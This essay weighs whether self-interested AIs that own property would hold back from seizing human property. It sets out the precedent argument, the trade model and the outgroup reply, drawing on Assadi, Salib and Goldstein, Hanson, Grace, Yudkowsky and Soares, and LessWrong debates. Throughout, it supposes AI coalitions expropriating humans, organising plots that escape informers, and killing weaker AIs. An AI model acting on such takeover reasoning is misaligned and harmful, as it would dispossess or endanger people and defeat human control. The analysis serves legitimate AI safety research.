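# Would Taking Human Property Endanger the Property of Advanced AIs?

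## The scenario in dispute and the terms it needs

Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI systems from doing large-scale harm, have long feared that AIs more capable than people would take what people own. Some writers now argue that AIs with savings and investments of their own would hold back out of self-interest, because seizing human property would make every owner less secure, including them. Critics of this precedent argument answer with the outgroup reply, which says that AIs could take from one clearly marked group, biological humans, and stay as secure among themselves as before.

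Guive Assadi makes the precedent argument at length in *The case for AI property rights*, an essay he last edited in January 2026. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI laboratories. Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast AXRP, interviewed Assadi in episode 48 and pressed him on what sort of world he had in mind, and the two agreed on a rough outline.

### An economy of working AIs and owning humans

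The scenario is set around 2100. For a few decades, AIs that were better than people at some kinds of work and worse at others held jobs alongside them, and so came to earn money and own property under ordinary law. AIs of differing ability now do practically all the work. In Assadi's illustration, weak "A" AIs, middling "B" AIs and strong "C" AIs divide the labour among themselves, and humans are less capable than all three. An AI can own land, shares and bonds and make contracts. Humans can own the same things, including companies that build AIs or supply their computing power, but no human owns an AI. People live on the proceeds of their assets, and AIs willingly sell to them.

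Assadi wants property rights only for AIs with fairly stable goals that persist from one situation to the next, and he did not think that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the company Anthropic, met that standard. AIs hold no property in their own right today. Peter Salib and Goldstein (2026) write in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that under current law an AI system has neither rights nor duties and belongs to whoever made it, like any other software. Salib told Filan in *44*, an earlier episode of the same podcast, that the head of an AI company could legally empty a digital wallet that one of its models had filled, because by default the coins would already be his.

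A rentier is an owner who lives on income from property and supplies no labour, such as a retired landlord who lives on rents. Every human in the scenario is a rentier. An agent is obsolete when no one will pay for its work any longer. Rentiers are often obsolete, but an obsolete agent with no assets is destitute rather than a rentier. If an obsolete agent has a great many assets, others could gain by taking its property.

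Expropriation means taking property with neither the owner's consent nor adequate payment, whether by force or by a change of law. A parliament that transfers a farm to the state for a token sum against the owner's wishes expropriates her, but a town that buys a house at full price to make way for a road does not, even if the owner would rather have stayed. The legal route matters here because AIs who ran the economy would probably not need an army to take property, since they could change the law.

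A coalition is a set of agents that together can impose their will on the rest. Shareholders who together hold 51 percent of a company's votes are a coalition for most purposes, though none of them could pass a motion alone. A singleton is a single agent, or a group acting as one, that no rival can check. One adult at home with two toddlers is an example. The adult may well follow rules about whose toy is whose, but the toddlers cannot enforce them.

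A focal point is an outcome that people settle on without agreement because each expects the others to settle on it. It is also called a Schelling point, after the economist Thomas Schelling. When a telephone call drops, both parties might ring back at once and find the line busy, or both might wait. If each expects the original caller to ring again, they avoid both problems without discussing it. Assadi thinks the security of property is a focal point. Owners respect one another's holdings because each expects the others to, and a widely observed seizure could upset that expectation.

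Suppose humans could neither stop AIs from seizing their property nor inflict serious losses on the AIs for trying. The dispute is then over whether AIs that cared only about their own ends would still have a reason to hold back.

### Trade, resistance and goodwill

AIs might spare humans for reasons unrelated to precedent. The best developed of these is trade, which is the reason given by Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong. Like Assadi, they would let AIs hold property, make contracts and sue, but their proposal relies on a different mechanism.

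Salib and Goldstein start from the present legal position, in which a company may switch off or retrain any AI whose goals differ from its own. An AI that foresees this has reason to strike first, and people who foresee that have reason to strike before it does. They put illustrative numbers on the choice:

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
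| AIs leave humans alone | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

The AIs do better by attacking, whatever the humans do. Attacking gets them 1,000 instead of 0 if the humans attack, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the humans do not. The humans face the same payoffs, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although both would prefer the 3,000 each would get if neither attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

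A treaty would not keep humans and AIs from going to war, because no court would survive a breach to hear the case. Small bargains might, because a court could enforce them in the ordinary way. For example, an AI could design a vaccine in return for computing time. In the model, each bargain is worth 3 to each side, and the parties can strike another the next day, whereas a war happens only once. After 1,667 bargains, each side has gained 5,001, more than a successful attack could bring.

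That total does not discount future gains. Salib and Goldstein say in a note that discounting would in general just raise the number of bargains needed, but this holds only for patient traders. If each side values a bargain one round away at a fraction *d* of the same bargain now, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − *d*), which passes 5,000 only when *d* is above 0.9994. At one bargain a day, an AI that discounted the future by more than about a fifth per year would still prefer to attack. This is not a serious objection, because the numbers are schematic and real commerce would involve far more bargains per day, but it shows that peace depends on a steady flow of gains that is large relative to the gain from attacking. Even then, war remains possible. If either side expects an attack, its best response is to attack as well, which is why Salib and Goldstein also value legal rights as a public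 signal that humans intend to trade.

Salib and Goldstein argue that humans would still have something to sell to AIs that were better at everything, because of comparative advantage. In economics, this means being able to do a job while giving up less than someone else would. Their example is a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. She would lose $500 in fees by doing it, so she pays a slower accountant $300. Likewise, an AI short of computing power might hire people to look after its servers, even if they were clumsy, and keep its own chips for work it valued more.

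The example works only if employing people does not use up whatever the AI is short of. People can live without AI chips but not without energy, so an AI short of energy would do better to keep it for itself and let the people go without. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this. They also accept the general point that if humans have nothing to offer, private law rights for AIs do not protect humans, and seizing human resources becomes the AIs' best strategy again.

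Rentiers can offer AIs their land and shares. Salib and Goldstein allow that AIs could gain by trading for resources alone, but only until the resources had changed hands. Under a lease, the landlord keeps the land, so the trade can continue, and both parties do better than if the land lay idle. But once an AI can take the land for free, doing so saves the rent, and the lease gives the AI no reason to keep the landlord.

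Assadi drops the requirement that humans be useful. He told Filan that in his version, even AIs that didn't want to hire humans would hold back from robbing them, because doing so might disrupt capital markets that AIs also depend on. The two positions also assume different players. Salib and Goldstein treat all AIs as one player and all humans as another, which they suspect may be literally accurate when the first human-level AI arrives. With only two players, no third party can see what happens to the humans and conclude that it might be next. The precedent argument therefore cannot be stated in that model, because it needs the AIs to be separate owners who watch one another.

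Fear of human resistance is another reason for restraint, as a calculation from Salib and Goldstein shows. Suppose a war would destroy 20 percent of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning. Fighting would then be worth half of the remaining 80 percent, or 40 percent of the original total, to each side. Both would do better under any peaceful division that gave each more than 40 percent. If the AIs were certain to win but the war were just as destructive, fighting would be worth 80 percent to them. Humans could still bargain for up to 20 percent because they could destroy that much. They would lose this protection only if the damage also fell to zero.

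The question in dispute therefore rests on a strong assumption, that humans can neither win nor do serious damage while losing. Assadi points out that weak groups, such as insurgents, often inflict serious losses on conquerors, but he treats this as a separate matter. Salib agreed with Filan that his own model does not apply to AIs with nothing to fear from a fight. Setting resistance aside isolates the effect of precedent, and anyone who thinks humans could still do some damage can add that back afterwards.

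The remaining reason is goodwill, since AIs might simply like people. Assadi is rather optimistic about this in the short run. He thinks Claude already has something like a love of humans, and he expects the first AIs with property to be easy to align, meaning that their makers could give them the goals they intended. But he expects the goals of later generations to drift as AIs copy and modify one another over many years, and property rights are supposed to protect people after that has happened. The dispute is therefore about AIs that are indifferent to humans, though not necessarily hostile. Assadi's example is the paperclip maximizer, a standard example in AI safety of an AI whose only goal is more paperclips. It could take a job, invest its wages and buy paperclips. If it had no prospect of winning a revolution alone, it would have to consider whether working or revolting would produce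 more paperclips.

### Conditions for the precedent argument

Without trade, resistance or goodwill, the precedent argument offers the only remaining reason for AIs to leave human property alone. It can protect human owners only in a world that meets four conditions.

- There are several AIs and none of them dominates. A singleton has no one to fear and no one to reassure, and Assadi grants that such an AI would have no selfish reason to spare human property. The number of machines is beside the point: a million copies that share one goal and act in concert are in effect one agent, as Salib and Goldstein note.

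- The AIs own something, and enough of it to worry about. An AI that is itself property loses nothing when property becomes less secure.

- The AIs expect to deal with one another for a long time, and they use past conduct to predict future conduct. If they all knew that some particular transaction was their last, a bad reputation after that date would cost them nothing.

- One property system covers humans and AIs. If the same courts and registers secure an AI's shares and a human's land, an attack on the land might cast doubt on the shares. If AIs kept a separate system among themselves from the beginning, the link would be much weaker.

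Of the conditions, ownership by AIs is the one humans have most control over, and it would require them to change the law. Filan asked Assadi who would pay to train an AI that could then keep its wages. Assadi suggested that companies could train AIs that willingly handed their wages over, or that the law could give the maker a partial stake in what the AI earned. Filan found the partial stake plausible but doubted the willing AI, because a company able to instil that much generosity could presumably instil respect for human property directly, which would make the precedent argument largely unnecessary. Assadi conceded that his proposal would be pointless if such control were sure to last forever. His case depends on the chance that control proves difficult or fades.

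Assadi expects AIs and humans to share a property system because AIs improve unevenly. They overtake people at some tasks long before others, so they should spend a considerable period working with people and owning things under human law before human labour loses its value. By then, he argues, they would be stuck with a system descended from ours. The slower the transition, the more plausible this is, since AIs that arrived suddenly with their own institutions would have much less invested in human ones. But even if AIs start out in a shared system, those with the power to change the law could later remove every human from the property registers without changing any AI's entry.

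## The argument that seizing human property would endanger every owner

The economist Robin Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, gave an early version of the precedent argument. Katja Grace, a researcher who writes about the risks of AI, later worked out how one seizure might lead to another, and Assadi applied the idea to an economy in which humans do no work. In its fullest form the argument goes like this:

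1. AIs own property, and their wealth depends on an economy in which owners feel secure.
2. No AI can take the humans' property alone. It needs a coalition, and forming one is costly and risky.
3. Once a coalition has taken one group's property, the next seizure is easier to organise, because everyone expects others to join in.
4. After a seizure from humans, each AI therefore has more reason to fear for its own property and for that of its trading partners.
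5. Owners who fear for their property work and invest less, so even AIs who keep everything find less to buy.
6. These losses outweigh what the AIs would gain from the humans' property.
7. AIs who care only about their own ends will therefore leave it alone.

### Why short people leave tall people alone

Hanson imagined that computers might run copies of particular human brains, which he called uploads, before anyone knew how to design an artificial mind. An upload could copy itself as often as somebody would pay for the hardware, so the number of uploads would grow rapidly and wages would fall. Much of what the uploads earned would go towards repaying the loans for that hardware, so people with shares in the lending firms could stop working and still get richer. Hanson asked what would stop this large, poorly paid workforce from refusing to repay people who did no work, and from seizing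 everything else as well.

He answered that short people could revolt tonight and kill all the tall people, and many other groups could do something similar if they coordinated. Such revolts are rare because short people know that blond people might be the victims next week, and because many of their friends are tall. The first reason is the precedent argument, and it works because short people differ from one another in other ways. A short blond man who joins the revolt helps establish that people may kill their neighbours for a physical trait, so he could later be killed for being blond.

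Hanson also considered the friendships important. He wrote that violence is more common between groups that live apart, such as neighbouring nations, or slaves and their masters. He therefore advised people to let uploads live and work among them, and to lend and sell to uploads through the same institutions that people use with each other. He thought it might be unwise to banish uploads to space or the sea, tax them especially heavily, or treat them as property. In a footnote, he extended the argument to AIs capable of wanting to revolt.

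Hanson returned to the subject fifteen years later in a blog post, *Prefer Law to Values* (2009). He compared a world of vastly more capable robots to a country where someone might choose to retire. A retiree has few skills to sell, so she looks for friends, low prices and safety from theft, and she cares little about what the locals value. Hanson thought people should judge future robots the same way and worry mainly about whether the robots would respect a law that protected human savings. He was disagreeing with most of the two dozen experts at a workshop, who thought it very important to give robots the right values.

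The comparison explains why people should want such a law, but a retiree can pick a country whose inhabitants already have reasons to enforce their law. Hanson's hope depends on the robots using the same law among themselves as with people. He also granted that the natives of a democracy might worry about immigrants who could vote to overturn the law the natives prospered under, and people would have the same worry about robots who ran the economy.

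Many readers responded with scenarios in which robots exterminate humans. The next day, Hanson's *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers* repeated the passage about short people and explained the drawbacks in more detail. Everyone else could agree today to get rid of retirees or the idle rich. Coordinating this would be difficult, so the victims would need to be numerous or wealthy enough to make it worth the effort. After doing it once, the majority would find it easier to do again, and each member would have more to fear. Hanson counted that fear among the drawbacks of the first seizure.

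He also listed other costs. Victims who mixed with everyone else would hear of the plan early, retaliate against whoever proposed it, suggest other victims and perhaps fight. Their deaths would disrupt business and upset people who cared about them. Most of these costs disappear if humans do no work and cannot fight back, and if AIs feel nothing for them. Humans who heard of the plan could still warn the weaker AIs, but nearly all the deterrence would have to come from fear of further seizures.

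### Small risks over many generations

Hanson's book *The Age of Em* describes an economy run by emulated minds, or ems, his later word for uploads. In a blog post criticising the book, the economist Bryan Caplan (2016) quoted Hanson's explanation of why ems might spare humans who live off their investments. Hanson writes that people today don't kill retirees for their belongings, partly because this would threaten the legal and financial system everyone relies on and partly because they have social ties to retirees. He admits the comparison is imperfect, since people expect to retire but ems don't expect to become human. But retired ems would be vulnerable in similar ways, so he thinks ems who shared law, finance and politics with humans might hesitate to kill humans for their property.

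Caplan objected that ems would have many opportunities to stop hesitating, because they think so fast that they experience millennia in one human year. If each generation of ems had a 0.5 percent chance of expropriating humanity, he wrote, the chance per human year would be around 40 percent. His figure implies about 100 generations a year, since 0.995 to the 100th power is about 0.61. The annual risk would stay below 1 percent only if the risk per generation were no more than about one in 10,000.

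Hanson replied that Caplan had misread him as offering more reassurance than he could. As Caplan quotes the reply, Hanson said that calling it "a reasonable hope" that humans would become the retirees of the new world was quite different from telling readers not to worry. Hanson also said he could say little about what would happen after the age of em, which would last only a year or two. Caplan asked again whether his calculation was wrong and, if so, why. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson later listed three substantive objections from Caplan's first post, about economic growth, torture and docile workers, but left out expropriation. Caplan himself didn't expect a massacre, because he thought employers would copy only docile people and ems would therefore pose no serious threat. His complaint was that Hanson's own assumptions led to a massacre.

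The calculation is weak in treating each generation's risk as independent. The uncertainty might instead be about what kind of society the ems would build. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that they build an unstable society, in which each generation has a 10 percent chance of robbing humans, and a 95 percent chance that they build a stable one, in which no generation ever does. The first generation's risk is still 0.5 percent, but the risk over 100 generations is only about 5 percent, because humans are at risk only in the unstable society. The precedent argument, if sound, is a reason to expect the stable society. Even so, Caplan's figures show how small the remaining risk per generation would have to be for human property to stay safe if AI societies changed as fast as AIs could think.

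Filan raised a similar worry with Assadi in their February 2026 interview, *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*. He suggested that each of many AIs might have a 0.5 percent chance of attempting some expropriation, and that once one had done it, the others would have less reason to hold back. With about 140 such AIs acting independently, at least one attempt is more likely than not. Assadi found this somewhat concerning, but answered that AIs might police one another because a seizure by any of them would undermine a system they all used.

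Policing might well stop a lone thief. But the precedent argument works only if AIs fear that one seizure would lead to others, and if it would, one reckless AI could set off the rest.

### The difficulty of organising a seizure

Grace used to think that law would protect people while AIs were about as powerful as humans, but not once AIs were far more powerful. She later changed her mind somewhat. An AI with power over a single human would take his property whenever it was worth more, after subtracting the cost of stealing it, than anything he might produce with it. But Grace thought it was a mistake to generalise from that case to a society with many AIs and many humans.

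Without law, the strongest coalition takes what it likes, and continuing conflict harms the group as a whole. Grace describes law as a commitment by a very large group to side with whoever is under attack in any smaller conflict. She uses the word only for rules that serve this purpose, so a parliament that made it legal to steal from Lebanese people would be breaking the law in her sense. The commitment holds as long as members with most of the power stand by it. Humans don't need any power of their own if enough powerful AIs uphold the law to make a majority against it hard to assemble. Three agents with as much power as everyone else combined could organise a takeover much more easily than millions could.

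One obstacle to such a majority is that plotters can be punished before they assemble it. They must approach many others without word reaching anyone who would call in the rest. Those they approach have reason to inform on them, because keeping quiet is also punishable. A larger plot is easier to notice, and the majority will take it more seriously. If each AI approached had a 1 percent chance of informing, a plot would have a 63 percent chance of exposure after 100 approaches and a 99 percent chance after 500.

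This defence works better against a coup than against a bill. Legislators do not ordinarily face punishment for proposing a bad law, so AIs who wanted humans' land could argue openly for changing the law and count their supporters. If the constitution protected property, they would need a larger majority, but they could still seek it safely.

The other obstacle would remain even if plotting were safe. Suppose an AI can either leave things as they are or join a majority that is certain to succeed in robbing a weak minority. If it joins, it gains a share of the loot but then belongs to a smaller group with a record of robbing minorities. Everyone now thinks it more likely that others would join another robbery, which gives everyone more reason to join one. An AI that might be in the next minority should subtract its expected loss from its share of the loot.

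Some AIs might be confident of always being on the winning side. Grace thought this didn't matter, because the plot would still need a majority, and the confident AIs would have fewer potential partners. For example, if they held 40 percent of the power, they would have to recruit less confident AIs with another 11 percent. But her point fails if the confident AIs hold more than half, since they then need nobody else.

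Robbing humans would also be an unusual first step in a series of seizures, because it wouldn't make the next majority easier to form. If 100 equally strong members throw out 10, the next majority needs 46 members instead of 51, but throwing out powerless humans leaves the threshold unchanged because they never counted towards a majority. Any new danger to the AIs has to come from a change in what they expect of one another, and Grace herself warned that this change would be smaller if an obvious line separated the victims from everyone else.

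Grace then asked whether her two obstacles depend on human compassion, which AIs might lack. She suspected that most people would refuse to rob a powerless minority even if it were safe and everything would go back to normal afterwards. The safety of the elderly and the left-handed is poor evidence for the power of law, because compassion would explain it equally well. The same goes for Hanson's retirees. Sociopaths aren't a good test either, because they live among people with more empathy and presumably behave differently than they would in a society of sociopaths.

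Grace suggested looking instead at groups that most people wouldn't mind robbing, such as criminals, certain foreigners, hated minorities and the dead. Some have suffered terribly, but her impression was that they usually fare much better than they would without law, though she said she hadn't looked into it extensively. Her conclusion that the obstacles to seizure aren't specific to humans therefore rests mainly on how those obstacles work. An informer can act out of fear of punishment, and a potential plotter can hold back out of fear for its own property, even if neither cares about the victims. She did expect less empathetic agents to find it a bit easier to organise a seizure, because moral revulsion puts some people off joining.

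### Alaska and the value of trust

Assadi illustrates the argument with Alaska, where property is worth roughly $1 trillion, excluding federal property. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of all their rights, and would easily win a war against them. Assadi thinks they refrain partly out of affection for Alaskans, but mainly because total expropriation would undermine trust in property and lead to economic catastrophe.

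Seizing human property would make other owners fear for their own. It would also hurt them indirectly, because people work and invest less when they might not keep the proceeds. Assadi told Filan that a restaurant owner who thought he might lose the place tomorrow might not clean the floors. His customers would then be worse off even if their own property were safe. Assadi cites the collapse of Russian output under War Communism to show how bad this can get, although the Bolsheviks took property from owners in general rather than from a single group.

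Shared equally, $1 trillion would come to about $3,000 for each American outside Alaska. Americans' private wealth is well above $100 trillion, so a 1 percent fall in its value would wipe out the gain. In general, if a seizure makes all property less valuable, the takers gain only if the percentage lost is smaller than the victims' share of the total. Alaskans own so little of the total that even a mild panic would leave the takers poorer.

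Humans might own a large share of an AI economy, at least at first. If they held 90 percent of all wealth, AIs would gain by seizing it unless doing so destroyed nine-tenths of the economy, whereas if humans held 1 percent, a loss of 1 percent would be enough to deter seizure. Assadi expects AIs to end up with most property anyway, because they will earn higher wages and invest them. The fear of setting a precedent would then protect humans least early on, when they were still rich and AIs had only just become strong enough to rob them.

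Some AIs might be so capable that nobody would rob them. Assadi thinks they would still avoid seizing human property because of those they employ or trade with. Filan imagined an economy in which the smartest AIs made up 60 percent of the workforce, weaker AIs made up 40 percent, and humans did no work. If the smartest AIs robbed the humans, the weaker ones might go on strike or refuse to work for the same wages. The extra labour costs could then exceed the value of the stolen property.

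Filan pointed out that the smartest AIs could kill the weaker ones too and run copies of themselves on the vacated computers. Assadi replied that computers are easier to destroy than land, so AIs that expected to lose everything could blow up their own data centre and leave nothing to steal. He also thought that small models might always be the best way to do simple, repetitive jobs, in which case the smartest AIs would have to replace the ones they killed. Both men said it is unclear how hard it will be to destroy such valuable computers. The weaker AIs would have no reason to strike unless they thought that what happened to the humans could happen to them.

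Assadi regards secure property as a focal point, so he holds that it does not depend on affection, shared values, a balance of force or even direct trade. He cites the anthropologist Christopher Boehm's account of hunter-gatherers as evidence that property doesn't rest on human instinct. A successful hunter had to hand his kill over to the group, and if he was not generous enough, the others might ridicule, ostracise or even murder him. If people came to respect property because it helped them coordinate, AIs without human feelings could do the same.

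The example also supports the other side, because hunter-gatherers coordinated on a different rule. Their groups regularly took from their best hunters, and people lived that way for most of human history. Secure private property is therefore only one of the rules a society can settle on. Assadi accepts that his argument works only if AIs would lose more than they gained by switching to another rule, such as one that protects property only for a single superintelligence, for AIs with superhuman skill at coordinating, or for AIs in general.

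He worries most about a single AI that very quickly outgrows everyone else. He told Filan that the risk of an outcome such as extinction or human slavery would be around 5 to 10 percent even if AIs had property rights, and perhaps twice that if they did not.

Assadi warns AIs not to assume that a seizure would stop at humans, citing Martin Niemöller, the Lutheran pastor known for his poem about not speaking out when the Nazis came for other people. Niemöller initially supported Hitler and had no objection to discrimination against Jews. He became a dissident only when the persecution spread further than he had assumed it would, to Christians with recent Jewish ancestry, including members of his own congregation. One case shows that persecution can spread this way, but AIs would want to know how likely that was before they gave up a fortune because of it.

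### Owners who produce nothing

Filan told Assadi that obsolete humans lack what protects Alaskans. Alaskans own guns and would put up some fight, and they produce things. They are also much like other Americans, and Filan said his own position was similar to an Alaskan's. Assadi had said that property rights are useful because they help people coordinate, for instance on who sleeps in which house, and because they encourage effort. Filan thought neither reason gave AIs much cause to extend property rights to humans who did nothing useful.

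His point about production is weaker than it looks. Robbing obsolete humans would not reduce human effort, because they would not be working. But the indirect loss in Assadi's argument comes from AIs who work less because they fear for their own property, and that loss does not depend on whether the victims worked.

A seizure of human property would give an AI reason to worry only if the AI shared whatever trait had made humans targets. If a majority of states robbed Alaska, a Californian would have reason to worry because he also lives in a state and would have learned that the majority was willing to rob one.

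Assadi's main answer was that the "A" AIs, the weakest kind in his illustration, would see what had happened to the humans just below them and conclude that they could be next. Filan objected that the A AIs would still be doing useful work, so the stronger AIs could exclude only those who did none. Assadi replied that the A AIs would probably be useless one day too, and would still own what they had saved.

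## The reply that AIs could take from humans alone

Assadi's answer depends on a weak AI seeing a robbed human as an owner like itself. According to the outgroup reply, the AI would see only a human. If a landlord evicts every tenant who keeps a dog, the tenants without dogs have no new reason to worry about their leases. Likewise, if AIs take property only from biological humans, an AI has no new reason to fear for its own property and can go on working, saving and lending as before. The AIs then get the humans' property without the economic damage described in the precedent argument.

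### How an obvious line helps the plotters

Grace acknowledged that both of her obstacles to a seizure would weaken in a society with one clear division. Plotters would no longer have to approach others who might inform on them. An AI that wanted to move against humans could assume that other AIs would side with AIs, and each of them could assume the same, so joining the seizure would be much safer. Grace added that the threat of punishment might even reverse, presumably because an AI that defended humans would be defying the majority.

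The fear of further seizures would weaken too. If an obvious boundary separates the victims from everyone else, and no other boundary is as obvious, people can treat the seizure as a special case. Grace compared this to a good stopping point on a slippery slope. The next seizure might not be as easy.

She therefore wanted people to keep the boundary blurred. Humans might be better off among a vast range of robots and mixtures of robot and human, with enough trade and friendship between them that nobody could easily predict who would side with whom. She thought it would be terrible to give humans and robots different laws from the start, or separate systems like those of foreign nations.

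Assadi makes a similar concession. After reviewing cases in which one society conquered another, he guesses that AIs would be more likely to expropriate humans if a sharply delineated and extremely powerful society of AIs suddenly encountered human society. He also thinks people could create such a division themselves by denying AIs any rights, citing slave revolts that led to indiscriminate massacres of free people. But he doubts that a natural boundary is enough to cause a conflict, because most natural divisions don't lead to war, and wars seldom aim at extermination. He attributes the exceptions to irrational ideology or to threats carried out to stay credible.

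War is a poor comparison because it harms even the winner. The AIs would lose almost nothing by seizing human property, and might need only a vote to do it. Peace between well-armed neighbours is little evidence that either would refrain from taking a fortune from someone who couldn't defend it.

### Hens' eggs and a city of mice

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI. They answer the precedent argument directly in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They begin by doubting that there will be a society of AIs. One AI might get far enough ahead to control the world, or several might build a single successor to pursue a combination of their goals. They consider this hard to predict,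 so they also ask what would happen if many AIs did need something like property.

Suppose two AIs agree to leave each other's property alone unless they first negotiate a trade. They do not have to include in their agreement that humans own most of the Earth. If humans are not much of a threat, the AIs lose nothing by excluding them and have more to divide.

Yudkowsky and Soares think it very unlikely that an AI would see another AI rob a human and refuse to deal with it as a thief. They argue that nobody who saw a man take eggs from a hen in his barn would conclude that he was a thief. He may be scrupulous about his neighbours' money, and they know that he treats hens and people differently, so the eggs give them no reason to worry about their own money. An AI could likewise respect other AIs' property and ignore human property without contradicting itself.

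The example works partly because everyone already expects farmers to take eggs. In the disputed scenario, AIs would have spent decades buying and renting from humans as though human titles were good, so taking human property would change what they expect of one another. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI thinks there is a 90 percent chance that its fellow AIs would rob nobody, a 9 percent chance that they would rob only humans, and a 1 percent chance that they would rob anyone too weak to resist. Then they rob the humans. That rules out the first possibility and leaves the other two at nine to one, so the AI must now put the chance that its fellows would rob any weak owner at 10 percent, up from 1 percent.

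If the AI had never thought other AIs might spare humans, its estimate would have been 10 percent all along, and the seizure would have changed nothing. Nor would the seizure have changed anything if the AI had separate reasons to be sure that other AIs would never rob one of their own. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest some such reasons, including that AIs could inspect one another's minds. Whether the claim that an AI learns nothing about its own risk is true therefore depends on what the AI already believed.

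To reassure one another, AIs could also write the law so that it explicitly protected their own assets. By 2100, many AIs might own land they had bought from humans, or hold the debts of human-owned companies. A law that voided human ownership might seem to threaten those assets too, so the AIs could cancel only what humans still held, confirm every title that an AI had bought from a human, and require whoever received a human's assets to pay that human's debts to AIs.

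Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a city whose laws put mice in charge. The mice make all the big decisions by running over a board with the options written on it. They own most of the property, and people must use it for the mice's benefit. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that the people would end up with almost all the real power, because the city starts so far from any equilibrium, but they don't claim to know when the arrangement would collapse or what would replace it.

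They are surely right about the city, but its mice govern as well as own property, whereas the humans in the disputed scenario need only own it. Many owners have no control over their property. A baby who inherits an apartment building can't collect the rent, but trustees do it for her, and the tenants don't divide the building among themselves. Adults care about babies and used to be babies, so she has protections that humans might lack among AIs. Still, her case shows that helpless owners can keep their property if powerful people have a reason to uphold their titles. Nobody has such a reason in the case of the mice, and the two sides disagree about whether AIs would have one in the case of humans.

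### The exchange on LessWrong

*The Problem* (2025) sets out MIRI's general case that AI could cause human extinction. Commenting on the copy posted to LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place, Roko Mijic objected that MIRI misunderstood how power works. He thought outcomes depended on markets, bureaucracies and other systems of interacting agents, and he expected AIs to come in dozens or hundreds of designs and to form competing firms. He argued that an AI firm that tried to seize everything would face the same problem as a cat food company that staged a coup to turn all the world's resources into cat food. The company would probably lose to the people whose job is to prevent coups, while its competitors kept improving their products. Mijic also argued that theft and murder destroy far more than they bring in, so a society of AIs would be bound to have property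 rights.

He admitted that those rights might exclude humans and leave them in the position of farm animals. He called this a possible equilibrium but thought it would be very hard to reach in small steps from the present. He thought AIs would more likely make their property system as inclusive as possible so that more agents would adopt it, and gave Bitcoin as an example.

A critic replied that groups able to coordinate often collude against weaker minorities. Property rights benefit everyone who has them, but a group can do better still by making rules that favour itself. The critic thought this would be stable if the group had enough force and if some marker let its members act against outsiders without turning on one another. If everyone may rob everyone, people on average spend more on protection than they gain from theft, but members who may rob only outsiders need no extra protection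 from each other and can keep what they steal. The critic's main example was American slavery, and the line between AIs and humans seemed clear enough to serve as such a marker.

Mijic answered that coordination isn't so simple. White Germans fought white Englishmen who were barely different from them, and both sides tried to ally with distantly related foreigners.

This shows that a visible marker needn't determine who fights whom, and an AI in conflict with other AIs might conceivably ally with humans. But countries at war look for allies who have soldiers, ports or raw materials. Humans who could neither work nor fight would have only their property to offer, and an AI strong enough to protect that property could simply take it.

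In another LessWrong discussion, a commenter imagined a Native American prophet who noticed that European nations had laws to keep the peace among themselves. The prophet advised his people to register as a nation, sign treaties and rely on the balance of power among the Europeans. The commenter thought this advice would have been disastrously wrong, because the Europeans fought each other constantly but still divided up much of the world more or less peacefully, often excluding their native allies. AIs with different designs, owners and goals might do the same to humans. If so, alliances between humans and AIs could be common for a while and still give humans no lasting protection.

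The Bitcoin comparison has a similar weakness. New users make a currency more useful because they have things to sell or want to buy things. While people still did much of the work, AIs would lose a lot by adopting a property system that excluded people. Once people did no work, AIs that excluded them would lose some customers but gain everything those customers owned.

Mijic was more convincing when he argued that excluding humans would be hard to achieve from the present situation. Like Assadi, he expected AIs that spread gradually through the economy to be tied to the property system they shared with people. He concluded that slowing AI down or concentrating it in a few hands would make exclusion easier, which directly contradicts MIRI's position. But excluding humans needn't be a large change, since AIs who ran the legislature could amend the definition of an owner.

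A third commenter brought up the enclosures in England, in which landowners took exclusive control of fields and pastures that villagers had used in common. This commenter thought the elite had deliberately impoverished most of the country while the economy continued to do fine. Someone else objected that England went on to lead the industrial revolution, with large and lasting gains for every social class, although many people became worse off in the short term. This was a defense of capitalism, but the same facts also fit the outgroup reply. If the landowners kept investing after the villagers lost their land, then one group can lose its property without making everyone else fear for theirs.

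### Pensioners and the Amish

Mijic's best argument in these exchanges was about people who don't work. Another commenter had written that humans take land from animals because animals can't resist, and that AIs would take land from humans for the same reason. Mijic replied that plenty of humans couldn't resist him either, but the police would come after him if he robbed them. In his view, animals lack protection because they are outside the property system. The commenter objected that this didn't explain why animals are outside it. The commenter argued that people never had an incentive to let animals in, because they wanted the animals' land more than their labour, and that independent AIs would have no incentive to keep humans in. Mijic then asked why the system doesn't dispossess pensioners, disabled people, and rich people who live off capital gains.

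He got several answers. People expect to grow old and want to keep their rights when they do. People who don't work often have relatives who do, and when the Nazis tried to kill people with severe mental illness and other disabilities, the victims' families resisted. Property systems have also excluded many groups, including slaves, children, and wives under coverture, the old legal doctrine giving a husband control of his wife's property. Mijic accepted this and said that what matters is whether the system includes you.

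Few AIs would have human relatives, and none would expect to become human, as Hanson admitted of his ems. The comparison with pensioners therefore helps humans only if AIs that expect to become obsolete think of humans as retired owners. If they think of them mainly as humans, an AI could vote to take human property and still expect to keep its own in retirement.

In a separate thread that Mijic started, a critic imagined 8 billion useless humans sharing a political system with 8 trillion AIs who did all the work. The AIs could vote for taxes on land and other property so high that humans went extinct. The critic thought that the difficulty of organising a seizure was the only protection retired people have today that might also protect humans from AIs, and expected much smarter beings to overcome that difficulty before long.

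Mijic replied that others could then take from the AIs in the same way, and that humans tolerate groups like the Amish. He also claimed more generally that firm property rights are an equilibrium when there are many players, nobody can be sure how power will shift, and the players either dislike risk or gain from investment, trade and specialisation. The critic asked how much the players had to dislike risk and how large the gains had to be, and suspected that the humans would die under slightly different assumptions.

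The Amish are weak evidence because they work and sell what they produce. Most of their neighbours would also be appalled to see anyone rob them, so Grace's worry about mistaking compassion for the effect of law applies here too.

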